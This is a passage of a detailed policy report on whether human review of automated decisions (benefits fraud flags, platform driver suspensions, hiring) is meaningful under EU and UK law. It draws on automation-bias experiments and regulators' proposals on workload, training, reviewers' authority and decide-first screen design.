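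The law is less clear about a claimant whose file the officer did read on a day when the other 99 went unread. Under the guidelines, only that claimant got a human decision. If the flag counts as the decision because officers usually follow it, Article 22 protects all 100 people. The second reading is easier to apply, since nobody has to reconstruct what the officer did in each case. It also means that an authority cannot defend a careless system by producing a few careful reviews.

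### Drivers locked out by software

Enforcement has concentrated on cases with no reviewer or with one who plainly did nothing. The clearest court decision on token review is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023 in a dispute between Uber and four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but according to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, the court examined the facts and found the reviews to be no more than "a symbolic act". *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

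The drivers had asked for information about the decisions, and three of the four won on that point. Whether a human review was genuine often matters because the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. A company that can point to a human reviewer may avoid the duty to explain altogether, so it has a reason to describe a quick click as a decision.

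In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, a sum that only Meta has exceeded under the GDPR (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*). The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and has stopped the practice, which the authority investigated for the years 2018 to 2022 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

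The size of the fine gives employers and platforms a strong reason to put a human between the software and the person it affects. But the ruling did not have to settle what that human must do. A platform that hired staff to confirm 300 suspensions a day might escape a finding of "complete absence" and then face the finding the Amsterdam judges made in 2023. No authority or court in these cases dealt with someone like the benefits officer, who has real power to reject a flag and once used it well, but gradually stopped.

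In recruitment, the British regulator found that many employers lacked even a token human check. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported in March 2026 on its contacts with more than 30 employers. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The legal publisher Chambers quotes the ICO's view that employers would need "a greater range of safeguards" than the evidence suggested they had. The ICO's sample was too small to estimate how common the problem is nationally, and it was not chosen to be representative. However, a draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

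Employers may believe they are using software only as decision support. A recruiter who interviews the twenty applicants at the top of a ranking makes twenty human decisions. But if nobody looks at the other 400, the software has rejected them, and the employer would have to treat those rejections as automated under both British and EU law.

### The United Kingdom permits what the EU forbids

The same lapse has different consequences in the two systems. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, but must tell people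 about them, let them give their views, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and parallel provisions cover the police.

Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute an idea that EU law leaves to guidelines and judges. Anyone assessing the involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could settle some of the questions that SCHUFA left open.

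Under EU law, an authority whose officers only click "approve" has probably acted unlawfully unless an exception covers it. In Britain, the same authority may automate the decision openly and offer a proper review to anyone who asks. This removes much of the temptation to pretend that a person reviewed the decision, but also a reason to employ someone to review it. The burden moves to the people affected, who have to find out about the decision, understand it and complain. In the earlier calculation, half of those wrongly flagged did not complain.

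The British rules still need interpretation. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. According to Inside Privacy, the draft describes the reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

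In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. The contract exception would have applied even if a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In early 2026 a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. As of early December 2026, Article 22 had not changed.

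### Duties to prepare and protect the reviewer

Article 22 mainly limits how an organisation may make decisions. It does not explicitly require the organisation to give reviewers enough time or to protect them from a manager who dislikes rejections. Two newer EU laws deal more directly with the reviewer's position.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include many decisions about benefits, hiring, credit and policing.

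None of these duties applies yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May 2026 member states approved a deal to amend the Act's high-risk rules and timetable. Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as these, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefits authority that installs flagging software today has about a year before Article 26 obliges it to train the officers who review the flags. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

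The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, requires platforms to employ enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

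| | What brings the rule into play | Main requirement concerning the human | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Banned unless an exception applies; human intervention on request | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Mostly permitted; human intervention on request | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
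| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of platform workers | Reviewers can override and have protection from reprisals | National laws due December 2026 |

Protection from reprisals addresses the one-sided blame that may have kept Polish counsellors from correcting profiles, but it may not be enough by itself. In the earlier example where wrong approvals seldom came to light, the officer gained nothing by overruling a flag that was certainly wrong. Even if legal protection removed all blame for a mistaken rejection, the officer would still gain nothing, because the ten minutes of extra effort would equal the ten minutes of trouble saved. Protection helps only if the officer also has time or something to lose by approving a wrong flag.

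The directive protects staff from retaliation that they can identify and prove. A reviewer who loses a bonus for closing too few cases may find it hard to show that rejecting the system's decisions was the reason. The directive also covers only platform work, so benefits officers, bank clerks and hospital doctors have to rely on general employment law.

### Is a duty to be aware of automation bias enforceable?

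The AI Act may be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias by name, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will have much effect. Under Article 14, providers must enable reviewers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider could read this as requiring only a paragraph in the manual. The medical students who prescribed with faulty alerts had received this kind of warning, and most still missed the unsafe medicine when the alerts were wrong.

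The duty also falls on a company that controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer sets the workload, chooses the staff and decides what happens to someone who rejects too many outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as extending the duty to employers, since "competence, training and support" should include help against a bias that the legislators considered important enough to name. But the text does not say so explicitly, and a court might disagree.

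Proof would be difficult even then, because awareness is a state of mind. An authority that tries to infer a lack of awareness from the bias itself needs more than one bad decision, since an officer can approve a wrong flag for many reasons. Researchers establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating an office's work as an experiment afterwards would be expensive. According to the paper, the most practical evidence would be an expert's opinion on the working conditions, supported by records such as the time stamps on each decision.

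An investigator also needs to know what the right decision would have been, and sometimes nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The software selects four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaches the provider's standard, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list may have deferred to the software, or may have read all twenty applications and judged that these four men and three women were the best. An investigator cannot tell which from the result alone.

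Proof is easier in the benefits office, because a payslip often shows that a flag was wrong. If the authority has kept time stamps, appeal results and daily approval figures, an expert could use them to make a good case that the officer had stopped checking. The objection about proof is therefore weaker for decisions that rest on a fact in the file than for those that rest on a judgement of merit.

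Another gap is that providers can exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules. They can judge that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this assumption can fail when staff rely too much on the system. A tool intended as a second opinion may become the only opinion once staff get used to it, and Article 14 would then not apply, because the provider had classified the tool as low-risk.

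One reason for the weak wording is that scientists disagree about what causes over-reliance and what reduces it, so a law that prescribed one remedy for every hospital, bank and job centre might prescribe the wrong one. Another is that pushing reviewers to distrust software can make them reject good advice, as the psychiatrists and recruiters in the experiments did without any encouragement. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge both points and suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the Act should refer to current research, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. They also argue that Article 14 already demands more than a notice, because it requires oversight to be effective. An authority that adopts this reading could ask the provider whether anyone has tested the system with real reviewers, and would not need to prove what a particular officer was thinking.

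Following the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. A well-trained officer who is aware of automation bias may still approve every flag because the queue is too long. On the wide reading of SCHUFA, those approvals would still count as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green objects to the whole strategy of relying on human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without making matters worse, as the policies expect them to. Because the policies assume that they can, governments can adopt systems that would otherwise look too risky, then blame the officer for harm that better software, or not buying the system, would have prevented. Green would require an agency to show,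 before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and would let the public examine the justification.

The first step is too sweeping if it means human checks never help. Reviewers can correct the software when they have information it lacks, as an officer does by reading a payslip or ringing an employer. Human intervention also has purposes other than accuracy. A claimant who can explain to someone why two employers appear on the same payslip has influenced the decision, whether or not the error rate falls. Allowing that influence was one of the original reasons for the European rule. Green's point about evidence still stands, because both replies hold only where reviewers read and listen.

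Defenders of Article 22 can answer the second step with SCHUFA. If a nominal reviewer does not exempt a decision from the rule, an authority gains no legal protection by appointing one and has a legal reason to make the review genuine. But this answer depends on enforcement. Uber's drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026, with an appeal still to follow. During those six years, a system with no human review, or only symbolic review, could look lawful from outside.

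Abolishing the requirement for human intervention would not by itself remove flawed systems. Britain has dropped its general ban and allowed more automation, and people get a review only if they ask for one. Green's alternative would make some systems harder to introduce. The benefits authority would have had to test beforehand whether officers with four and a half minutes per flag could catch the wrong ones. The officers would have passed in the first weeks, and only a requirement to repeat the test after six months would have shown that they had stopped reading the files.

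## Which changes to jobs, training and authority are proposed?

A benefits authority could try to keep its officers reading files after six months by giving them fewer cases, training them differently, or changing what happens to them when they disagree with the software. European data protection authorities have published long lists of such changes, but for most items they give a plausible reason and no experiment. Training is the main exception, but the experiments on it were laboratory studies lasting a few hours.

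### What status do the guides have?

The EDPS makes the broadest proposals. Its TechDispatch of September 2025 discusses why oversight fails and how organisations could improve it. In May 2026 the EDPS turned this advice into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but the EDPS states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool", so the answers do not establish whether an institution's decisions are lawful. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), considers the checklist useful well beyond the EU institutions, for example to companies preparing for the AI Act.

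The Dutch authority released the final version of its guide on 23 July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guide as practical help and leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone substantially. Respondents to the consultation had wanted more on both points, and several had also asked about the guide's legal status, according to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The question about legal status was reasonable, because outsiders can easily mistake the guide for a set of rules. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), describes it as mandating clear interfaces and requiring manageable workloads. But the authority had written much of the March draft as questions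 for organisations to ask themselves, and stated there that it was not a checklist.

Such advice can still matter in practice. In August 2025 the authority urged the Dutch tax administration to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against Article 22, and cited the guide in the accompanying explanation, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its criteria in a blog post, the least formal of these documents. It recommends checking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, suitable preparation, independence, and the means to do the job, including information and time. For example, a prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision cannot change the software's prediction of reoffending, so the officer's involvement does not count as human intervention.

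The EDPS also advises against using a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm until its developers have dealt with the problem. It gives no figure for "frequent", but software that wrongly accuses one in ten of the claimants it flags might well qualify. In that case, the authority should correct how the software matches records before it spends money on better reviewers.

### Workload limits, breaks and support

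The most concrete proposal comes from the EDPS, which suggests limiting the number of cases each operator handles per shift so that a growing queue cannot reduce the time for each file. The AEPD gives the example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single amount of time suits every decision, and advises organisations to measure, before putting a system into use, how long reviewers need.

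In the benefits office, suppose a correct flag takes four and a half minutes to confirm and a wrong one takes 20 minutes to overturn. If one flag in ten is wrong and the officer finds them all, the average is 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 20, or about six minutes. An officer could then check 74 flags in a 450-minute day instead of 100. The authority would need about a third more officers, or would have to let some flags wait. Waiting does little harm here because the claimant's payments continue, but a quota on applications for a first payment would leave people without money.

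A cap on reviews gives officers more time to read files but doesn't give them a reason to do so. By the sixth month the officer approves most flags within seconds, so lack of time no longer explains the unopened files. A cap would probably help a new team more than one that has already stopped reading. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on aviation, which notes that urgency can make automation bias worse. This supports giving reviewers more time, but an employer can't use it to work out how much.

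The EDPS also wants operators to have no other tasks while they oversee a system. This proposal has better experimental support, although the EDPS does not mention it. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only job. The benefits authority would have to find someone else to answer the phone and deal with the waiting room. The improvement may be modest, because the people who searched for rare letters also had no other task, and their minds still wandered.

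The EDPS proposes mandatory "cool-down" periods for high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, to protect operators' judgement and well-being. Content moderators are obvious candidates, though a ten-minute break every hour would take up a sixth of their working time. The EDPS doesn't specify a length or cite a study, so employers would have to test what helps. Breaks may relieve distress without restoring attention to a familiar signal. In the five-day experiment on security warnings, attention recovered only partly even after a night's rest.

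The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests personal support, such as a confidential adviser, help from colleagues and resilience training, and sharing decisions within a team so that nobody is solely responsible for a case. These measures address strain rather than misplaced trust, so a well-supported officer may still approve incorrect flags. But employers owe some support to moderators who watch violence all day, whether or not it improves their decisions.

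### Rotation and the loss of expertise

The EDPS checklist says in one line that operators should move between tasks to avoid habituation, but the EDPS cites no test of rotation. An officer who spends some weeks on other work might notice the word "fraud" again on returning to the flags. The partial overnight recovery in the warning experiment makes this plausible, though nobody in that experiment stayed away for weeks.

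Rotation also leaves several causes of reduced checking unchanged. An officer who believes that 99 flags in 100 are right will still believe it after a month at another desk. Wrong flags will be as rare as before, and managers may still reward speed.

The main drawback of rotation is that staff get less experience in each job. Suppose the software confuses a claimant with someone of the same name once in 1,000 flags. An officer who reads 100 flags every working day sees this error about once every ten working days. If the officer rotates among four jobs, the average gap grows to 40 working days, or roughly two months. New officers would take four times as long to learn what the error looks like, and experienced ones would have more time to forget it. Rotation therefore makes it harder to build and keep the extra skill that, as Bainbridge argued, people need when something has gone wrong.

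Rotation may be nearly impossible in specialised work. The AEPD expects anyone disputing an automated diagnosis to be a health professional in the relevant specialty, so a hospital cannot simply swap its radiologists and cardiologists for a month.

The choice of the other task matters. A month at the reception desk would give the benefits officer a rest from the flags, but the officer would learn little about them. A month on complaints might offer both rest and learning. Complaints probably contain a higher share of wrong flags than the daily queue, and claimants usually bring the missing payslips, so the officer would see which mistakes colleagues had approved and get a more accurate idea of how often the software is wrong. Deciding claims without the software for a while could also maintain manual skills.

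The argument for rotating staff rests on the likely causes of over-entrustment and desensitisation. An employer could test it cheaply by rotating half a team for six months, leaving the other half in place, and comparing how many known errors each half catches. Until someone does, rotation between related tasks is worth trying in an office with several kinds of casework, but the argument is too weak to justify breaking up a small team of specialists.

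### Warning staff or letting them experience failures

The EDPS wants training to cover how the system works, where it fails, how to override it and which kind of error does more harm. For example, overlooking a breast cancer may be fatal, whereas blocking an honest customer's payment causes annoyance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that reviewers should know how often the algorithm is wrong, and that trainers should not present it as infallible or better than people.

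Trainers can tell staff in a presentation that a system may fail, or let them work with one that does. Psychologists in Berlin compared the two approaches in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis against the raw readings, but had other tasks at the same time.

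In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid, and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test, it handled nine faults correctly before failing to report the tenth. It later missed another fault and, at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis.

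In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half of the students experienced an early failure, but in this study it was a wrong diagnosis. Here too, the researchers had warned all the students to cross-check.

| Share of students who made the error | Warned only | Warned and had experienced a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% | 18.2% |
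| Missed the second unreported fault (Bahner and colleagues) | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis (Bahner and colleagues) | About 74% | About 74% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 20.4% | 4.5% |

The students learned to guard against the particular kind of failure they had seen. Those who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch when the aid gave no alarm, but they were no better at questioning what it told them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not keep a closer watch when there was no alarm. Reichenbach and colleagues also cite a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which operators who had experienced failures in training became less complacent with the aid.

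The EDPS cites the experiment on missed alarms as evidence that exposure to failures in training can reduce automation bias. The experiment supports this for omission errors but found no benefit for commission errors, such as approving a wrong flag. The study by Reichenbach and colleagues is better evidence that such training can reduce commission errors. A course for the benefits office should therefore include both wrong flags and unflagged claims with mistakes.

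The second row of the table also shows that students who had only heard a warning could learn quickly from a failure on the job. But they had to miss a fault first, and in the benefits office a missed fault would mean a family without income or an overpayment. An officer would learn nothing from a wrong approval if nobody reported it back to them.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the result of Reichenbach and colleagues if "prevented" means eliminated entirely, since two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But it is a useful warning against expecting a training course to eliminate the bias.

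Reichenbach and colleagues also tested whether a long run of correct advice makes people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. It made no significant difference whether students had seen 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure. A single failure had much more influence than a series of successes. However, trust gradually recovered after the early failure as the aid kept working, and the sessions lasted two hours at most, so the study cannot show whether one bad experience in training still makes an officer careful six months later. If the effect fades, staff need to experience failures regularly, which seeded errors could provide.

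People can look at evidence without using it. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. An officer might likewise open a payslip out of habit and still approve the flag it contradicts.

Training that exposes staff to failures takes more work than a presentation, because someone has to prepare realistic cases with known answers and update them when the software changes. Trust fell sharply after one failure, so a course made up mostly of failures might teach algorithm aversion. A sensible course would mix wrong outputs with many correct ones and tell staff the system's real error rate. The students in both experiments received only a general warning, so the results do not show how much a specific figure would help.

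### The power to overrule the system and to stop it

Reviewers may have authority on paper without knowing how to use it. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, monitoring software flags an employee as underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change it. The EDPS recommends stating in the task description that operators may override the system. This is easy to do and removes one source of doubt, though it will not help an officer whose supervisor dislikes overrides.

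The AEPD looks for pressure on reviewers, such as an employer limiting how many decisions staff may dispute, or discouraging questions about a system because it has invested so much in that system. The Dutch authority's draft recommends that reviewers not be punished for rejecting an output if they turn out to be wrong, and that training say so explicitly. In Poland, where counsellors rarely corrected profiles, a trainer had told staff the opposite, warning that they would "have to explain themselves".

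Protection from reprisals has a drawback too, because an officer could clear a friend's claim and call it an honest mistake. The Dutch authority accepts that employers must still be able to assess the quality of reviewers' work, so rejections can still be checked under such protection. The Polish case makes it plausible that fear suppresses corrections, but it does not show how much protection alone would have changed.

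The EDPS also proposes "stop-the-line" authority, which would let an operator who suspects a systemic fault pause the whole system, again without risk of reprisal. The phrase comes from factories where any worker can halt the assembly line. Suppose an employer's payroll file reaches the benefits software twice, doubling the recorded income of 40 claimants. Rejecting 40 flags at 20 minutes each would take almost two working days. Pausing the system would take one decision and also protect claimants whose flags had gone to less attentive colleagues.

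This power is useful only if someone recognises the pattern. If the office spreads the 40 flags over 20 officers, each sees two and may take them for ordinary mistakes. Officers need a way to compare what they see, and someone must be available to investigate. DLA Piper advises companies to settle in advance who may pause a system and how quickly.

Stopping a system over a false alarm can also do harm. Stopping fraud flags for a day delays some investigations, but stopping software that pays benefits could leave thousands of people without money. An organisation that uses such payment software needs a manual fallback before it lets staff stop the system. The EDPS cites no evaluation of stop-the-line authority in offices that make decisions about people, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how repeated errors add up.

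### What should reviewers answer for?

An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) suggests a way to hold reviewers accountable while still protecting them from blame. Students worked on a simulated flying task with an automated aid, and the researchers made different groups accountable for different parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit.

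Holding officers accountable for the number of flags they close is unlikely to make them check more and may make them check less. Accountability for accuracy treats a wrong approval and a wrong rejection alike, which avoids the one-sided incentive to approve.

The experiment is difficult to apply in an office, which, unlike the researchers, usually does not know the right answers. A supervisor can count closed cases every evening, but finding out which decisions were wrong requires someone to re-examine the files. Unless the authority pays for that, it will tend to rely on the figures it already has. The participants were also students in a laboratory, with no careers to protect or backlogs to clear.

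### Training that reaches managers

Officers do not set their own quotas or decide what supervisors count, so the EDPS also proposes refresher training on oversight for top management and regular reports on how oversight is performing. It does not specify what the training should cover or how often managers should attend, and it cites no evidence that such courses change their decisions. But a few hours of a director's time cost little compared with hiring a third more officers. The calculation of 74 flags a day would be good teaching material because it would show directors what a target of 100 implies.

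Training could follow the format of existing AI ethics courses. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions in which small groups find the ethical problems in a realistic project, choose practical measures and defend the trade-offs. The sessions are designed for engineers, ethics committees, policymakers and students, so a version for benefits managers would need cases about queues, staffing and targets.

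The EDPS also advises organisations to reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. If an update removed most errors caused by late payslips but increased mix-ups between people with the same name, experienced officers would keep looking for the payslip errors.

### Institutionalised distrust

These measures all try to make the individual reviewer more reliable. In 2023, Laux instead proposed that institutions should expect overseers to be biased, mistaken or self-interested at times, and build in safeguards for when they are. The proposal draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's work on democracy. The EDPS summarises the proposal's six principles, which would apply to the benefits office roughly as follows.

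| Principle | What it would mean for the benefits authority |
|---|---|
| Justification | Report in detail why it needs the software and what it expects from it |
| Periodic mandates | Limit or rotate the terms of auditors and review panels |
| Collective decision-making | Involve several people or bodies in supervision |
| Limited institutional competence | Give each oversight body a narrow mandate |
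| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants challenge the system and its oversight in court |
| Transparency | Disclose whether human oversight is genuine or symbolic, and publish the results of tests |

These principles move much of the responsibility from the officer to the authority. If officers miss most wrong flags, the authority has to publish the test results and justify keeping the system with its current oversight, rather than simply reprimand whoever signed a case that reached the newspapers. It would have to do this before a scandal, while it can still change the software or the staffing.

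Laux proposes rotating auditors and panel members so that they do not grow too close to the institution they supervise, whereas rotation in the EDPS checklist is meant to keep staff attentive. A panel member who reviews the system four times a year is unlikely to become habituated to it, and a benefits officer who sees 100 flags a day has little influence to abuse. Evidence that limited terms keep auditors independent would therefore not show that rotating officers keeps them attentive.

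Most of the principles also affect daily casework only indirectly. A detailed justification and a right to go to court do not give the officer more time per file, although they may make it harder for the authority to defend allowing so little. Laux acknowledges that the principles would not guarantee risk-free systems, and describes them as a scaffolding for local arrangements. The EDPS adds that they may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. For example, adding members to a panel will not produce more disagreement if everyone on it believes that claimants usually cheat.

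The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. If an authority recorded and queried every case in which an officer rejected the software's recommendation, but never examined its own targets or the software's error rate, it would discourage the disagreement it employs officers to provide.

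## Which changes to the review task help people judge for themselves?

An officer with enough time, good training and a supportive manager still works from a screen, and designers choose whether it shows the software's verdict first or only after the officer has read the file. They can also mix in other cases, add reasons and confidence figures, or send the case to a second officer. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly in short sessions with members of the public.

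### One flag on two screens

Suppose a claimant declared €400 in wages for March, but the tax records show €800. The employer had sent in a payslip and later a corrected copy, both of which are in the file, and the benefits software added the two together.

On a screen that shows the score first, the officer sees the claimant's name, a fraud risk of 87 out of 100 in red, and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". If the officer opens the file at all, they do so to find out where the €800 comes from. Two payslips of €400 seem to explain it, so the officer approves the flag and the payments stop.

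On a view-first screen, the officer sees the claim, the tax record and the payslips, but no score. Before going on, the officer has to enter what the claimant earned in March and whether any income is unexplained, which requires reading the payslips. One is marked "corrected". The officer enters "€400" and "nothing unexplained". The score of 87 appears only after that, and the officer can then keep or change the answer.

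An attentive officer could notice the correction on either screen, but the red score makes it easier to miss because people adjust too little from the first information they receive. Psychologists call this anchoring. In its draft guide, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that marking someone as a "potential fraudster" can anchor the reviewer. It also notes that a red score can suggest fraud where there is none, and prefers a more neutral display.

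*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software that helps to analyse tissue samples, reports that participants moved on average about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, and moved further under time pressure. They moved towards the AI's assessment whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, although moving halfway can be sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are.

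The view-first screen is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes the person think about the case. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

### Does deciding first improve decisions?

In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some rounds participants had no AI, and in others they immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. The remaining rounds used cognitive forcing, in which participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

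| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing raised the share of right answers more than threefold when the AI was wrong, but participants still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

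Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so participants must have lost about as much when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. Working back from the averages, forcing lowered their accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72 to about 67 per cent. Suppose the same gains and losses applied to 100 fraud flags, ten of them wrong. The officers would correctly clear about two more people and wrongly clear between four and five more. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if stopping an honest claimant's payments did at least two and a half times as much harm as letting a dishonest one carry on. Many people would say that it does. (The loss is an estimate from rounded figures, and the true one could be smaller.)

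*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to official work. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty. A supposed AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards. Across this and a second experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging.

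Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then click to confirm or modify it, so they never have to state a view of their own. They disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures are weaker evidence of deference than they appear, because the 18 per cent covers only the high-risk ratings and officials may have had good reason to agree with many of the others.

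Professionals with a better-performing system gained less from deciding first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers at once, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it tended to make their diagnoses less accurate. But the radiologists who saw its answers at once gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also followed its mistakes.

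Earlier studies cited by Fogliato and colleagues also had mixed results. One found marginal gains from deciding first, and another found no difference. Barot compares five ways of combining human and machine judgement, and favours those in which the person forms an independent view. She adds that people may find it hard to change a decision they have made, and that the method works best when they have not yet settled on an answer.

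Deciding first therefore makes most sense when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. The officer with two payslips, one marked "corrected", has good grounds for an independent view. A bank employee who sees only the information the credit model has already used lacks such grounds, and might stick with their own guess when the model's is better.

### The cost in time and goodwill

The veterinary radiologists who decided first took no longer than the others. But a benefits officer who now approves flags within seconds would take much longer, because a screen that asks for their own view first would make them do the review they have been skipping. The time added by a forced wait is easier to calculate. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 flags a day adds 50 minutes, a ninth of the working day.

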